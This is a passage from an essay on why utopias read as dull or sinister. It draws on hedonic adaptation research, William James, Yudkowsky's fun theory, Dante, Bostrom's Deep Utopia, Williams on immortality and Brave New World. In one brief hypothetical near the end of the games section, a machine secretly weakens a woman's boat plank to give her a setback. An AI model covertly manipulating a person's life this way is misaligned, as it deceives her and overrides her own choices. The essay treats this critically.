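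Some of this fading may only be a change in how people use the scale. After moving into a better house, a person may expect more from a life they would rate 8 out of 10, and so go back to answering 7 even though they are happier than before. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* makes this argument, using plots of people's satisfaction over ten years. Of 1,127 people whose satisfaction had changed by more than one point in total, only 147 looked as if they might have returned to where they began.

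Pleasures do tend to fade, but often only partly, and the pain of the worst misfortunes fades least. This favours utopias that mainly remove misfortunes. Variety also seems to help happiness last. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a model in which people get used to an improvement more slowly if it brings them varied experiences and if they keep appreciating it. Someone who spends a pay rise entirely on restaurants will tire of it sooner than someone who spends it on many different things. The model suggests that Voltaire's lovers would get bored, but people in a large city with good libraries, sports clubs and concerts need not.

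Yudkowsky also argues against the contrast account by pointing to people with congenital analgesia, who are born unable to feel physical pain. If removing pain made mild pleasure feel painful, these people should find an ordinary pleasant day unbearable. Yudkowsky says he has never heard that they do.

He is only saying what he hasn't heard, and his remark covers less than Orwell's theory does, because people with analgesia can still feel relief from loneliness, tiredness or disappointment. They also have to check themselves constantly for cuts and burns. Still, if pleasure depended on physical pain in particular, somebody would probably have noticed that people with analgesia lacked pleasure.

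### William James leaves Chautauqua

The people in these studies all lived in the ordinary world, but the philosopher and psychologist William James spent a week in a place he thought resembled a utopia. It was the summer assembly at Chautauqua Lake in New York State, where thousands of people came for lectures, religion, music and exercise. The assembly had a college, a choir of seven hundred and constantly running soda fountains, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James described it in "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture printed in his *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899).

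James went for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week, spellbound. When he left, he was astonished to hear himself say "Ouf! what a relief!" He wanted something savage to set the balance straight, even something as bad as a massacre. He had found the place too tame, its culture second-rate and its goodness uninspiring. He decided that it lacked danger and struggle, and that human emotions seem to need "the sight of the struggle going on".

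James changed his mind on the train to Buffalo, when he saw a workman high up on an iron building. He realised that he had been looking at life "with the eyes of a remote spectator". He had wanted to see the heroism found in romances, and had failed to notice the courage of people who worked every day on bridges and freight trains and in cattle yards. Later in the lecture he granted that there must have been some hidden inner effort even at Chautauqua. People usually quote his first reaction without these later thoughts, which makes it sound like strong support for Orwell.

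James praised hard work, but he did not think it was enough to make a life significant. He quoted Walter Wyckoff, a writer who had worked as an unskilled labourer demolishing buildings at West Point and found no pride or sense of achievement, only grinding toil and a longing for the signal to stop. Wyckoff's workmates had plenty of hardship and relief, but James thought that such a life usually lacks an ideal, something new to the person who holds it and worth making an effort for. He believed that a life becomes significant when somebody combines an ideal with courage and endurance, and that people would always have the chance to do this, however much society changed.

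If happiness is relief, as in Orwell's theory, a good life needs something bad to be relieved from. But if James is right, it needs something difficult to attempt, which a utopia could still offer after abolishing hunger.

If James had been getting used to Chautauqua, he should have grown bored during the week, but he says he was charmed until he left. A week may be too short for adaptation, and he was a guest on holiday who didn't have to make a life there. Even so, his contempt came when he stopped living there and began to consider the place as a spectacle, as readers of utopias always do.

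### What stories need

Writing manuals tell authors that a story must have conflict. Yudkowsky quotes blunter versions from two novelists who also wrote writing guides. Orson Scott Card said that stories are about people's pain, and Jack Bickham said that every scene must end in disaster. As a child, Yudkowsky couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters, as he would have wanted in real life.

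A good life doesn't have to meet the requirements of a good story. Yudkowsky asks his readers when assassins last shot at them, and whether their lives seem emptier without that. He also lists some stories he considers among the greatest, including the *Iliad*, *Romeo and Juliet* and *The Godfather*. He finds them all tragic, and nobody would choose to live through them.

If this is right, an accurate account of a happy day in a real eutopia will be dull, and a writer who adds enough trouble to make it exciting will make the society look worse than it is. Karnofsky's observation that utopias sound dull because they lack conflict fits this explanation and the contrast account equally well.

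Yudkowsky suggests a further reason why happiness reads badly. Readers are distant from the events in a book, so writers have to exaggerate feelings to affect them, and pain is much easier to make extreme than pleasure. A novice can cause intense pain in seconds with one kick, but Yudkowsky expects that equally intense pleasure would take a very skilled person hours to produce. He also thinks there is no ordinary way to make someone feel as good as torture makes them feel bad. Perhaps, he suggests, most great stories are tragedies "because happiness can't shout loud enough" to reach the reader. A contented evening with friends may be one of the better things in life, but it gives a writer very little to exaggerate.

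Some readers replied that *Serious Stories* exaggerated the importance of tragedy. One pointed to comedies such as *Don Quixote* and *Lysistrata*, which is still funny after more than two thousand years, and to *The Shawshank Redemption*, which ends happily and was then at the top of a popular ranking of films. These are good objections to the claim that great stories must be tragic, but they hardly affect the claim that stories need conflict. Don Quixote is often beaten up, and the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* spends most of the film in prison.

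### A world with no stories

Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this defence of utopias. When he was younger, he imagined a future in which an AI granted everyone's wishes, and concluded that nobody could write a story set there, because a character with a problem would wish it away. At first he saw this as a difficulty for novelists, but he later came to think it might have been a warning. Perhaps he couldn't think of a story he would want to read about that world for the same reason he wouldn't want to live in it.

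He noticed that stories in which everything goes right are worse than dull. He found it grating when a hero defeats the villain effortlessly, and wondered whether a life without setbacks would feel the same to the person living it.

A life can be very good for years without producing anything worth writing down. A happy marriage or a rewarding job has long stretches that would bore a stranger, so we can infer almost nothing about how somebody's week went from the lack of a story about it. It would be more worrying if nobody in a whole society could ever have a story, because the people there might have no goals that they could fail to reach and no choices that made a difference. In the world of wishes, effort has no purpose. That seems to me a real loss for the inhabitants, whether or not anybody writes about them.

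Yudkowsky suggests that a story may need striving but not pain. On this view, an easy victory irritates readers because the hero didn't have to try. He says the idea could perhaps be tested without much difficulty. Researchers could write several versions of one plot, varying how hard the characters work and how much they suffer, and ask people which version they would rather read and which life they would rather have. If readers enjoyed the versions with much effort and little suffering, writers would have less excuse for dull utopias.

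It may be hard to separate struggle from suffering completely. Anyone who really wants to win a chess match will be disappointed to lose it, and a struggle that nobody could lose would be a poor one. But disappointment at chess is much milder than starvation, and a world could end starvation while still having chess matches that people are disappointed to lose.

Yudkowsky's own preference is close to this. He thinks the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering by redesigning the nervous system is probably feasible. But he is more attracted to a world that removes only the pain that destroys people, and makes people strong enough to bear the rest, so that there are broken legs and broken hearts "but no broken people". One could write stories about that world, and its inhabitants could still understand ours. He admits that he may like it only because it is a smaller change.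 Fun theory is his name for the study of what else would keep life in a very good future worth living.

### Dante's hell and heaven

Orwell remarked that heaven is as great a flop in literature as utopia, while hell has a respectable place. Dante's *Divine Comedy*, from the early fourteenth century, allows a fairer comparison of heaven and hell than most works because the same poet described both. *Inferno* has 34 cantos and *Paradiso* has 33, in the same verse form, so if readers prefer *Inferno*, the reason can't be that Dante lacked talent.

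Many readers do seem to prefer *Inferno* to *Paradiso*. Shelley wrote in *A Defence of Poetry* (1821) that the best critics had reversed the popular judgement, admiring *Paradiso* most and *Inferno* least. T. S. Eliot, in his 1929 essay on Dante, thought modern readers find damnation easier to accept as material for poetry than blessedness, yet he called the last canto of *Paradiso* the highest point that poetry had ever reached. Neither surveyed readers, so their remarks are evidence only of literary opinion, but they do show that Orwell was too quick to call heaven a failure in literature.

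*Inferno*'s popularity is a problem for the contrast account. Hell is as permanent as heaven, so if endless bliss becomes dull because nothing interrupts it, endless torment should too. Orwell could answer that people adapt less to misery than to pleasure, and the research on disability would support him. He could add that the damned have their memories for contrast, but so do the blessed. Francesca, whose husband killed her and her lover, tells Dante that nothing hurts more than remembering happy times in misery. Piccarda, a nun in the lowest sphere of heaven, remembers the men who dragged her out of her convent.

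The need for conflict explains the difference more easily. Francesca's punishment never changes, but her account of how she fell in love keeps the reader interested. Ulysses describes his last voyage, and Count Ugolino describes starving in a tower with his children. All three stories happened on earth, where things could still go wrong. When Dante asks Piccarda whether she would like a higher place in heaven, she says that she and the others want only what they have, which makes it hard to continue a plot.

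*Paradiso* has other disadvantages, though. It comes last, so readers who give up on the poem partway read about hell but never reach heaven. It also contains long explanations of theology and astronomy, including a lecture on the dark spots on the moon. Dante even compares some readers to people in small boats and warns them to turn back before they get lost. Readers who find *Paradiso* boring may be reacting to these explanations rather than to the happiness it describes.

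The poem's admirers also have a story to follow, because Dante is not yet blessed. He struggles to understand what he sees, saints examine him on faith, hope and love, and his sight grows stronger until he can look at God. An ancestor tells him that he will be exiled after he returns home. His time in heaven involves a great deal of striving and little pain, which supports Yudkowsky's suggestion. But Dante is a visitor, and the poem makes heaven interesting to read about without showing that Piccarda has anything left to do. Some later novelists have similarly set their action at a utopia's border.

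### Boring to read or boring to live in

If a utopia bores a reader because it lacks danger, misery or a villain, it is probably boring only as a story. People need these things in stories far more than in their lives, and research on adaptation gives little reason to think they would be miserable without them. They would stop being delighted by their health and safety, but both would still be worth having.

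It is a worse sign if the days are all alike or nobody has anything left to attempt, because the reader may then have noticed something wrong with the life itself. Repeated pleasures do fade, and James was probably right that people want an ideal to work towards. The days of Voltaire's lovers are all alike. Swift's Houyhnhnms may have both problems, since they lead uneventful lives and avoid passion, and Orwell thought that even the disgusting Yahoos had more possibility of development.

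Most utopias that people call boring are harder to classify, because a summary leaves out whatever effort the inhabitants make. Members of *Walden Two* spend much of their free time on music, chess and tennis, which makes the place sound like a pleasant retirement home. That description omits that a chess player who is a pawn down isn't bored, and that someone learning a difficult violin piece may fail at it for months.

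## Could life without serious problems stay worth living?

Readers can agree that peace and health are worth having and still doubt that people who had secured them for good would find much to live for. In a world without war, poverty or disease, someone learning the violin could still fail at a difficult piece for months, but they might wonder why they should bother if a machine could play it perfectly and nobody needed to hear it.

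This question reflects a worry about eudaimonic stasis (from *eudaimonia*, Greek for flourishing), a condition in which everyone flourishes and nothing important is left to change or achieve. A web search finds no page that uses the phrase, but the worry is common. The philosopher Harvey Lederman notes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025) that Bill Gates has asked what purpose people would have if they solved hunger and disease and the world kept getting more peaceful.

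### Effort, novelty and hope

The worry combines three claims:

1. Effort is pointless, because nothing important depends on it.
2. Novelty runs out, because people eventually do everything worth doing.
3. Nothing remains to hope for, because life is already as good as it can get.

A life can have novelty, effort that matters or an expectation of improvement without the other two. A tourist with a thousand cities still to see has plenty of novelty, though nobody needs the tourist to go. A monk who has said the same prayers daily for forty years has very little novelty, but he may think nothing matters more than his effort. A nurse may expect her hospital never to improve and still be right that her patients need her.

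An answer to one claim may therefore not answer another. For example, an endless supply of new music won't console someone who wants to be useful, and a useful job may not help someone who has grown tired of everything after nine hundred years.

### Fun theory

In fun theory, "fun" includes learning, love, challenge and beauty as well as amusement, according to *Fun Theory*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays. Fun theory is partly a reply to opponents of longer lifespans, who often treat endless boredom as a decisive objection.

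Yudkowsky condensed his essays on the subject into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for writers who want to imagine a world where people might want to live. He gives reasons for the laws but hardly any evidence, so they are hypotheses about what people need.

Several of Yudkowsky's proposals answer the claim that effort is pointless. He recommends replacing low-quality drudgery with high-quality challenge, since an easier video game isn't always a better one. He also wants people to do things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand, and to grow stronger over the years. By these standards, a dishwasher is an improvement, but a machine that plays the violin for you isn't if you wanted to play it yourself.

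Yudkowsky also thinks that people shouldn't have to compete with vastly superior minds. The lion Aslan in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books and the machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are so powerful that the human characters hardly matter. He thinks either people would have to change emotionally so that they no longer mind being unnecessary, or the superior minds would have to keep well away from whatever people are doing. Competing with billions of other humans causes a similar problem. Many people in an ancestral band of about fifty could be the best at something, but hardly anyone can be the best in the world.

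The laws about novelty depend on how fast a person learns. A child enjoys noughts and crosses until she realises that careful players always draw, after which more games teach her nothing. People who become cleverer use up such games sooner, but they can also take up chess, which would have baffled them before. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to become more intelligent, fast enough to make sense of what they have already experienced but not so fast that they can't absorb their new intelligence. This would delay boredom, but it would prevent it altogether only if new challenges opened up as fast as people exhausted the old ones, and nobody knows whether they would.

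His answer to the loss of hope is that each person's life should keep getting better, in ways they look forward to but can't predict exactly. This is a modest demand for a life of ordinary length. A life that improved by 1 percent a year would be a little over twice as good after eighty years. After a thousand years it would be about 21,000 times as good, which is hard to make sense of.

The improvements could shrink instead. If each year's gain were half the previous year's, life would get better forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first year's. After ten years the gains would be about a thousandth of their original size, too small for anyone to notice. So continuous improvement is a good answer for people who live to eighty or a hundred, but a doubtful one for people who live for thousands of years.

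Yudkowsky's demand for lasting consequences concerns both effort and hope. He says that playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story, because the games have no long-term effects. One reader objected that players can learn from virtual experiences and discuss them afterwards. That seems right, and makes the condition easier to meet than he suggested. Members of a chess club, for example, can have rivalries that last for decades.

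Yudkowsky concedes that a true eutopia will have few victims to rescue, and he advises anyone who wants to confront lethal dangers to do it now. People there could still care about their friends and families, and about truth, freedom and shared projects.

### A first day and a later one

Yudkowsky's first law is that writers should picture a typical day in the life of someone who has been getting used to utopia for a while. A tired peasant is delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but two months later he may not be having much fun.

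Suppose Ruth, a hotel cleaner of fifty with bad knees and overdue rent, arrives in a utopia. On her first day, doctors repair her knees and she learns that she will never owe rent again. She sleeps until ten, then has a long lunch by the sea with her sister. An author who stopped there would have a happy scene, but most of the happiness would come from the contrast with the life she had just left.

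By her four-thousandth day, about eleven years later, she has long since stopped noticing her knees. In one version of this utopia, machines do everything and nothing she does has any consequences. She sleeps until ten and has a long lunch by the sea, as she has on thousands of other days, but without the relief she once felt.

In another version, she and three neighbours have spent two years building a wooden sailing boat, which none of them had done before. Yesterday she steamed a plank too hastily and it split, so today they have to cut another, and she owes a neighbour an apology. She knows far more about wood than she did a year ago. She and her sister plan to sail in spring to an island neither has seen.

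This day meets most of Yudkowsky's conditions, but it would sound worse than the first day in a summary, because it involves a sixty-one-year-old woman with sore hands apologising about a plank. A writer who wants to advertise a utopia will be tempted to describe the lunch rather than the apology.

The second version also has a weakness. A machine could build the whole boat before lunch, and everybody in the boatyard knows it.

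### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. Machines could then do everything better than people, so nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". People could also alter human nature as they like. The book consists mostly of fictional lectures in which an older Bostrom tries out ideas while students interrupt him.

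In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for a world where machines do all the paid work. According to Hammerton's (2024) review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Bostrom considers this problem relatively superficial. People would need a culture that taught them to use their leisure well, on things like art, sport, nature and conversation.

Under deep redundancy, leisure activities lose their practical purposes too. Many people jog to stay fit, but tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. Someone who studies Italian to talk to their in-laws could have a machine edit the language into their brain. Ruth could become a good carpenter overnight, without the practice she would need under shallow redundancy.

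The Independent quotes Bostrom as warning that people will either be bored out of their minds or turn themselves into passive "pleasure blobs". He responds to this danger by distinguishing boredom from boringness. Boredom is a feeling, which people could switch off if they could alter their own minds. Boringness is an objective property of an activity or a life, and it might remain even if the person were thrilled.

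His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who rewires his own mind so that he delights in making table legs. Peer is certainly not bored, but many readers will still think his life is boring. They might only mean that it would bore them, which is no problem for Peer. But they might mean that his life lacks something valuable, which he couldn't gain by changing how he feels.

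Bostrom thinks that even a civilisation that had stopped developing need not be boring in this objective sense. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, he compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose fixed rules keep producing new patterns. He also points out that some pleasures hardly depend on novelty. A person's 162,330th cup of tea, which they might drink on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

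He is less sure that the supply of interesting art is endless. If it ran out, he suggests, people could change their standards of interest a little and notice finer differences. This is uncomfortably close to Peer's solution, because people who are free to adjust what interests them could end up making themselves interested in table legs.

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, arranges Bostrom's proposals by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. The table follows that order.

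| What a person insists on | What a solved world could offer |
|---|---|
| Feeling good | Safe, permanent bliss, including the feeling that life is meaningful |
| Appreciating something beyond their own feelings | Great art and completed science, with a mind better able to appreciate them |
| A pleasant ordinary life | Tea, walks, novels and games |
| The possibility of failure | Sport, or climbing a mountain without help |
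| Making a difference to somebody | Competing for a community that cares about the result |
| A purpose that nobody made up to keep them busy | Religious observance, or carrying out a dead grandmother's last request |

The proposals about making a difference can be contrived. In one, a person arranges to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. Alexander calls this a little gimmicky and suggests a more natural case, the World Cup, which supporters care about a great deal. Kirkus Reviews mentions Bostrom's observation that more people cheer a soccer goal than the eradication of a disease.

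Machines make people redundant only where the result is all that matters, and in much of ordinary life it also matters who acted. The grandmother's request is a good example. A machine could put flowers on her grave, but it couldn't be the grandchild who remembered to bring them. The same is true of keeping a promise, visiting a friend or apologising to a neighbour about a plank.

Bostrom doubts that this protects as much as people might hope. He suggests that loving parents might let a robot bring up their child, because it would never lose patience. Lederman replies that much of caring for someone consists of meeting small needs, and that the value of helping each other could outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better. For example, if a machine took over bedtime stories from a father who reads badly, he and his child would both lose something, and the child would gain very little.

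### Being needed

Some critics think Bostrom's substitutes leave out what matters most about work. Agatonović (2025), in the journal *Humanology*, objects that work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. Lederman explains that the young Karl Marx went further and thought people realise their human nature by producing what others need. On that view, a world without necessary work would be a disaster even if it offered many hobbies.

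Lederman agrees that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that its disappearance would be a loss, but he thinks love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for it. He also points out that most work is unpleasant. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about doing as he pleased, and it inspired a movement among overworked young people. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, similarly argues that work is meaningful only for a minority. He thinks many of the others enjoy the company at work but not the tasks, and could find that company without the tasks in something like a much improved village.

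Chapman gives no figures, and the minority could be quite large. Lederman's best argument is that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it deprived you of the chance to be a hero. That argument doesn't depend on how many people like their jobs. A surgeon who misses operating once there are no more tumours has lost something real, but no patient should agree to have a tumour so that the surgeon can keep operating.

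Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could compensate for a lack of meaning, but Hammerton objects that Bostrom's book doesn't explain how to weigh them against it. Bostrom also offers a theory on which a life can be meaningful without producing anything good, for instance through loving and appreciating what is good. But he doesn't defend it systematically against rivals, such as the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires a person to produce value in the world. Lederman claims that love and art would outweigh the loss of work, but likewise doesn't explain how to weigh them against it.

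Despite his conclusion, Lederman still has fits of dread about a future without work. He compares this to how people in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps, mourn their dying dialects, which had separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts from a time when chestnuts were a staple food. Even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. If Lederman is right, people can grieve for a way of life while knowing that its replacement is better, and readers who dread a workless utopia may only be grieving for the life they would leave behind.

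The economist Robin Hanson complains in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom asks how people like himself, academics in rich Western societies, would want to spend eternity. Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which people in other societies have wanted. Hanson expects the beings of the far future to have very different values from ours. He is probably right, but this matters more for predicting the future than for deciding whether people like us would find such a world worth living in.

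### Three hundred years at the age of 42

The best-known argument that novelty runs out is Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973), a philosophical paper named after a play by Karel Čapek. As *Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (2012) summarises the plot, Elina Makropulos is 42 when her father gives her an elixir that keeps her at that age for 300 years. She could then take it again, but by then life bores her, and she chooses to die.

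Williams thought that any endless life would eventually become like Elina's. People need desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Someone whose character never changes will in the end satisfy or lose interest in all these desires. Someone whose character keeps changing may find new interests, but Williams doubted that this would help, because their aims would become so different that they would have little reason now to look forward to that future life.

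John Martin Fischer, another philosopher, replied that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can may never want to climb it again, but someone who enjoyed a good meal on Monday will probably want another by Thursday. People don't usually give up music or sex because they have already tried them. If they space these pleasures out and mix them, there is no obvious point at which they should stop enjoying them.

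Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin later distinguished desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people. A parent might want a warm chocolate chip cookie, or might want their child to enjoy one. Desires about other people look even harder to exhaust, as long as there are new people to care about.

Repeatable pleasures may still not be enough, since Voltaire's lovers had plenty of them. Long-lived people would probably need projects as well. Mortality Matters' *Meaning & Death* agrees with Fischer that some projects can never be finished but says he overestimates how many. It accepts his point about pleasures, arguing that repetition doesn't use up the value of something good in itself.

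Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion: some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to assume they would be one of them. This is a serious concern for anyone who would have to live forever, but much less so for someone who, like Elina, could decide every few centuries whether to go on.

Elina is also a poor test case because she was the only person living so long. The people she knew kept dying, and she had to use a series of aliases. In a utopia where everyone lived for centuries, she could have kept her friends and her name. Williams's argument also doesn't apply to utopias such as Bellamy's or Morris's, whose inhabitants die after lives of roughly ordinary length, which are too short to run out of things to read.

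### Something to look forward to

Chapman, unusually, thinks people would be better off without hope. In his view, they use it to avoid the present by supposing that what matters is something that may happen one day. If AI satisfied every desire and left nothing to wait for, people would have to pay attention to what was in front of them, which he thinks could be good for them.

This criticism of hope goes too far. A prisoner who hopes for release isn't making a mistake, and someone who looks forward to dinner with a friend can still enjoy lunch. But Chapman is right that people can live well without always having a better future to look forward to. Few people would call a happy afternoon worthless because the next one was unlikely to be better.

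The claim that nothing would remain to hope for is also mistaken about individuals, who could still have hopes even if their society had no further progress to make. In a civilisation that has cured every disease and will never have a better government, a child may still want to learn to swim, and a woman may be waiting to hear whether someone will marry her. Billions of people have already fallen in love, and that doesn't seem to have made the experience worse for those who came later.

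People would still have things to hope for, because no technology can satisfy everyone's hopes. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that only one person can come first in a contest and that people can't all control each other. He thinks Bostrom underplays this. Schwitzgebel also expects self-copying AI systems to multiply and compete for resources. Even a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light would have finite energy, so its members would have plenty to strive for.

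If Schwitzgebel is right about competition, the world may never become solved in Bostrom's sense. That removes the threat of stasis, but it is hardly good news for anyone who has to compete with a superintelligence for small gains. His point about contests is more comforting. Two teams can't both win a cup final, so the supporters of at least one will always have something left to hope for.

### Keeping a challenge when a machine could do it

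Ruth and her neighbours could have a boat by lunchtime if they asked the machine, but they have decided to build one by hand. A critic may say that this makes it a pretend challenge. Yudkowsky warns in one of his laws that offering people a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they refuse to take it.

Sport suggests that life without serious problems could stay worth living. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and thought they could give people a purpose when machines met all their needs. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects" because it also covers things like the race to the South Pole. He says that he knows of nobody who quit the high jump after the invention of mechanical flight, and that the Greeks raced on foot long after they had domesticated the horse.

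People who call a challenge unreal may mean that somebody has decided the result in advance, as when a race's organisers have chosen the winner. Nobody has decided the result in Ruth's boatyard, where the plank really did split and the boat may leak.

They may instead mean that the consequences of failure are too mild. Alexander especially liked Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. But he also saw that it is unclear what to do when the dying climber shouts that they have changed their mind. Such zones seem unnecessary for most purposes. A pianist who plays badly at a concert risks only embarrassment, and that is enough to make most pianists practise.

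The remaining complaint is that nobody needs the result, but that is already true of every game people play. The last six miles of a marathon are still hard even though the runner could have taken a bus to the finish. If the point of an activity is to do it yourself, having a machine do it for you doesn't give you what you want.

When people do want the result, they lose something by refusing the machine. Someone who insists on learning Italian by ordinary study will spend years unable to talk properly to their in-laws, when the machine could have let them do so tomorrow. Yudkowsky's warning about refused shortcuts seems most convincing in cases like this. Chess players can ignore a computer's advice more easily because they lose nothing useful by doing so. A world like Bostrom's would therefore threaten useful skills more than it would threaten games, and Suits himself feared that people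 with only games would end up wanting productive work back.

Chess gives some evidence of what happens when a machine becomes better than people at something they love. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Lederman says that chess has never been more popular. But top professionals now have to study the moves that computers rate highest, and Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, thinks their skill now lies largely in imitating a machine.

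Some players cannot get over being outclassed. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired, saying that even if he became number one "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Yudkowsky's law about superior minds predicts this reaction. But it seems to be more common among top players, for whom being the best is part of the reason to play. Average club players have always known that thousands of people could beat them.

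Better science might also spoil sport by making it predictable. Alexander imagines a computer that can work out from a person's genes and training exactly how much they will lift a year from now. Whoever missed the fewest training sessions would then win the weightlifting final. He is probably right that this would be dull to watch. The lifters might mind less, since many marathon runners know roughly what their finishing time will be and still want to run.

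Mathematics is a harder test than sport, because mathematicians care about the answers. Burke reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and threw mathematicians into crisis. Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, had already objected to comparing mathematics with the high jump, saying that people want to see a human being jump but want the product of intellectual work. Lederman replied that people might come to value the activity instead. Fields Medal winner Akshay Venkatesh seems to him to suggest such a future, in which mathematics is about human understanding.

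That would suit a student, who can enjoy understanding a proof whoever found it, but not someone who had hoped to be the first to prove the theorem. Lederman admits that he finds little consolation in it himself. A world with machines like these does close off some lives that people now admire and that many have grown up hoping to lead, though very few ever have.

It also matters who keeps the challenge in place. Ruth and her neighbours all know about the machine and have agreed not to use it, as footballers agree not to pick up the ball. Suppose the machine had secretly weakened the plank because it calculated that she needed a setback. Her day would feel the same, but she would be right to be furious if she found out. Yudkowsky's laws rule this out, since he thinks nobody should choreograph another person's life and prefers stable rules that are the same for everyone. If a utopia gave its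 people challenges, they would have to know which ones they could call off.

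## Why do peaceful and prosperous worlds read as sinister?

Ruth would be furious if she learned that a machine had secretly weakened her plank. The rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) interfere with people's lives far more than that, yet almost nobody is furious, because the rulers have shaped people's feelings too.

Readers tend to find this world sinister, not just boring. Its people have peace, health and plenty, which most readers want, so something else about it must make it seem sinister.

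### What the World State supplies

The story takes place in the year 632 "After Ford", when ten Controllers govern two billion people. Nobody goes hungry or fears death, and people stay youthful until they die. The lower castes do seven and a half hours of light work a day, then play games, have sex with whomever they like and go to the "feelies", films whose sensations the audience can feel. Anyone who is still upset can take soma, a drug that lets them escape their troubles for a while.

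The Controllers condition people to consent before they are old enough to refuse. Technicians grow embryos in bottles, splitting a single egg into as many as 96 identical twins, and starve lower-caste embryos of oxygen to limit their intelligence. Nurses give Delta babies electric shocks as they crawl towards books and roses, so that the babies will hate both for life. The authorities think reading would waste the community's time, and they object to flowers because enjoying them is free and keeps no factories busy.

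Older children hear moral lessons through their pillows as they sleep. A World State specialist in sleep-teaching calculates that a hundred repetitions a night, three nights a week for four years, comes to 62,400, and remarks bitterly that this many repetitions make one truth.

Earlier rulers machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green and gassed two thousand lovers of culture at the British Museum before deciding that conditioning was slower but surer than force. Their successors hardly need violence. When some Deltas riot because they have lost their soma, the police spray them with more of it and play a recorded voice that begs them to be happy and good. Two minutes later, the rioters are in tears and kissing each other.

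The novelist Margaret Atwood calls the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* a "softer form of totalitarianism" than the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a later foreword, quoted in Time's *New World Reconsidered*, Huxley predicted that governments would study the problem of "making people love their servitude".

### The right to be unhappy

The main objector is John, known as the Savage. His mother came from the World State, but he grew up on a reservation in New Mexico and took most of his ideas from a volume of Shakespeare. After his mother dies, he throws the Deltas' soma out of a hospital window, and the police take him to Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe.

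Mond admits that the World State's rulers gave up great art, free science and religion for stability, and he agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies. He thinks actual happiness "always looks pretty squalid" beside the drama of misery, which is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that happiness can't make as strong an impression.

John replies that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond says John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond then adds the right to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis and cancer, to starve, to catch typhoid and to be tortured. After a long silence, John claims them all.

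Mond's argument in this exchange is unfair, because hardly anything John asks for requires typhoid. A person vaccinated against it can still read *Othello*. John also claims only the right to be unhappy, and he could have that right without being unhappy.

John doesn't take this way out. He moves to an abandoned lighthouse, where he starts making a bow and catches himself singing as he works. Ashamed of being happy, he goes inside, makes an emetic of mustard and hot water, and then whips himself. He has briefly found a life with difficult work and no typhoid, but neither he nor Mond seems to consider it an alternative.

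Huxley came to think this was the novel's main fault. According to Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, Huxley regretted in 1946 giving John only a choice between the World State's insanity and his own lunacy. Morton made a similar objection. He thought John's answer was logical if human nature never changes, if stability depends on fitting each person to one job, and if happiness means being a good fit. He rejected all three assumptions, though later events did not support his confidence that the Soviet Union was disproving them.

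### Removing one feature at a time

The World State combines several features that a reader may dislike. The reader can get some idea of which ones make it sinister by imagining it without each one in turn.

A drug alone doesn't make a society sinister. Without soma, people in *Brave New World* would have more bad days and the government would be less secure, but the nurses would still be giving babies electric shocks. Huxley also gave a drug to the people of his later utopia, *Island*.

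**Shallow pleasure** also explains less of the unease than it seems to. Suppose the Controllers in *Brave New World* replaced the feelies with Shakespeare and used sleep-teaching to make 96 identical twins adore *King Lear*. The twins would have better taste, but their world would be at least as creepy as the original.

Uniformity provides much of the visible horror in *Brave New World*. As John kneels beside his mother's body, five identical children with chocolate on their faces ask whether she is dead. Twins are not sinister in themselves, and the scene would be less nightmarish if each child had a different face and hobby, but somebody would still have damaged their brains before birth.

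Removing the castes would make a bigger difference, because nobody would have a reason to damage the embryos. Mond says a society without castes can't work. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, the most intelligent caste, and within six years the Alphas were fighting a civil war over who had to do the dull jobs. When 19,000 were dead, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

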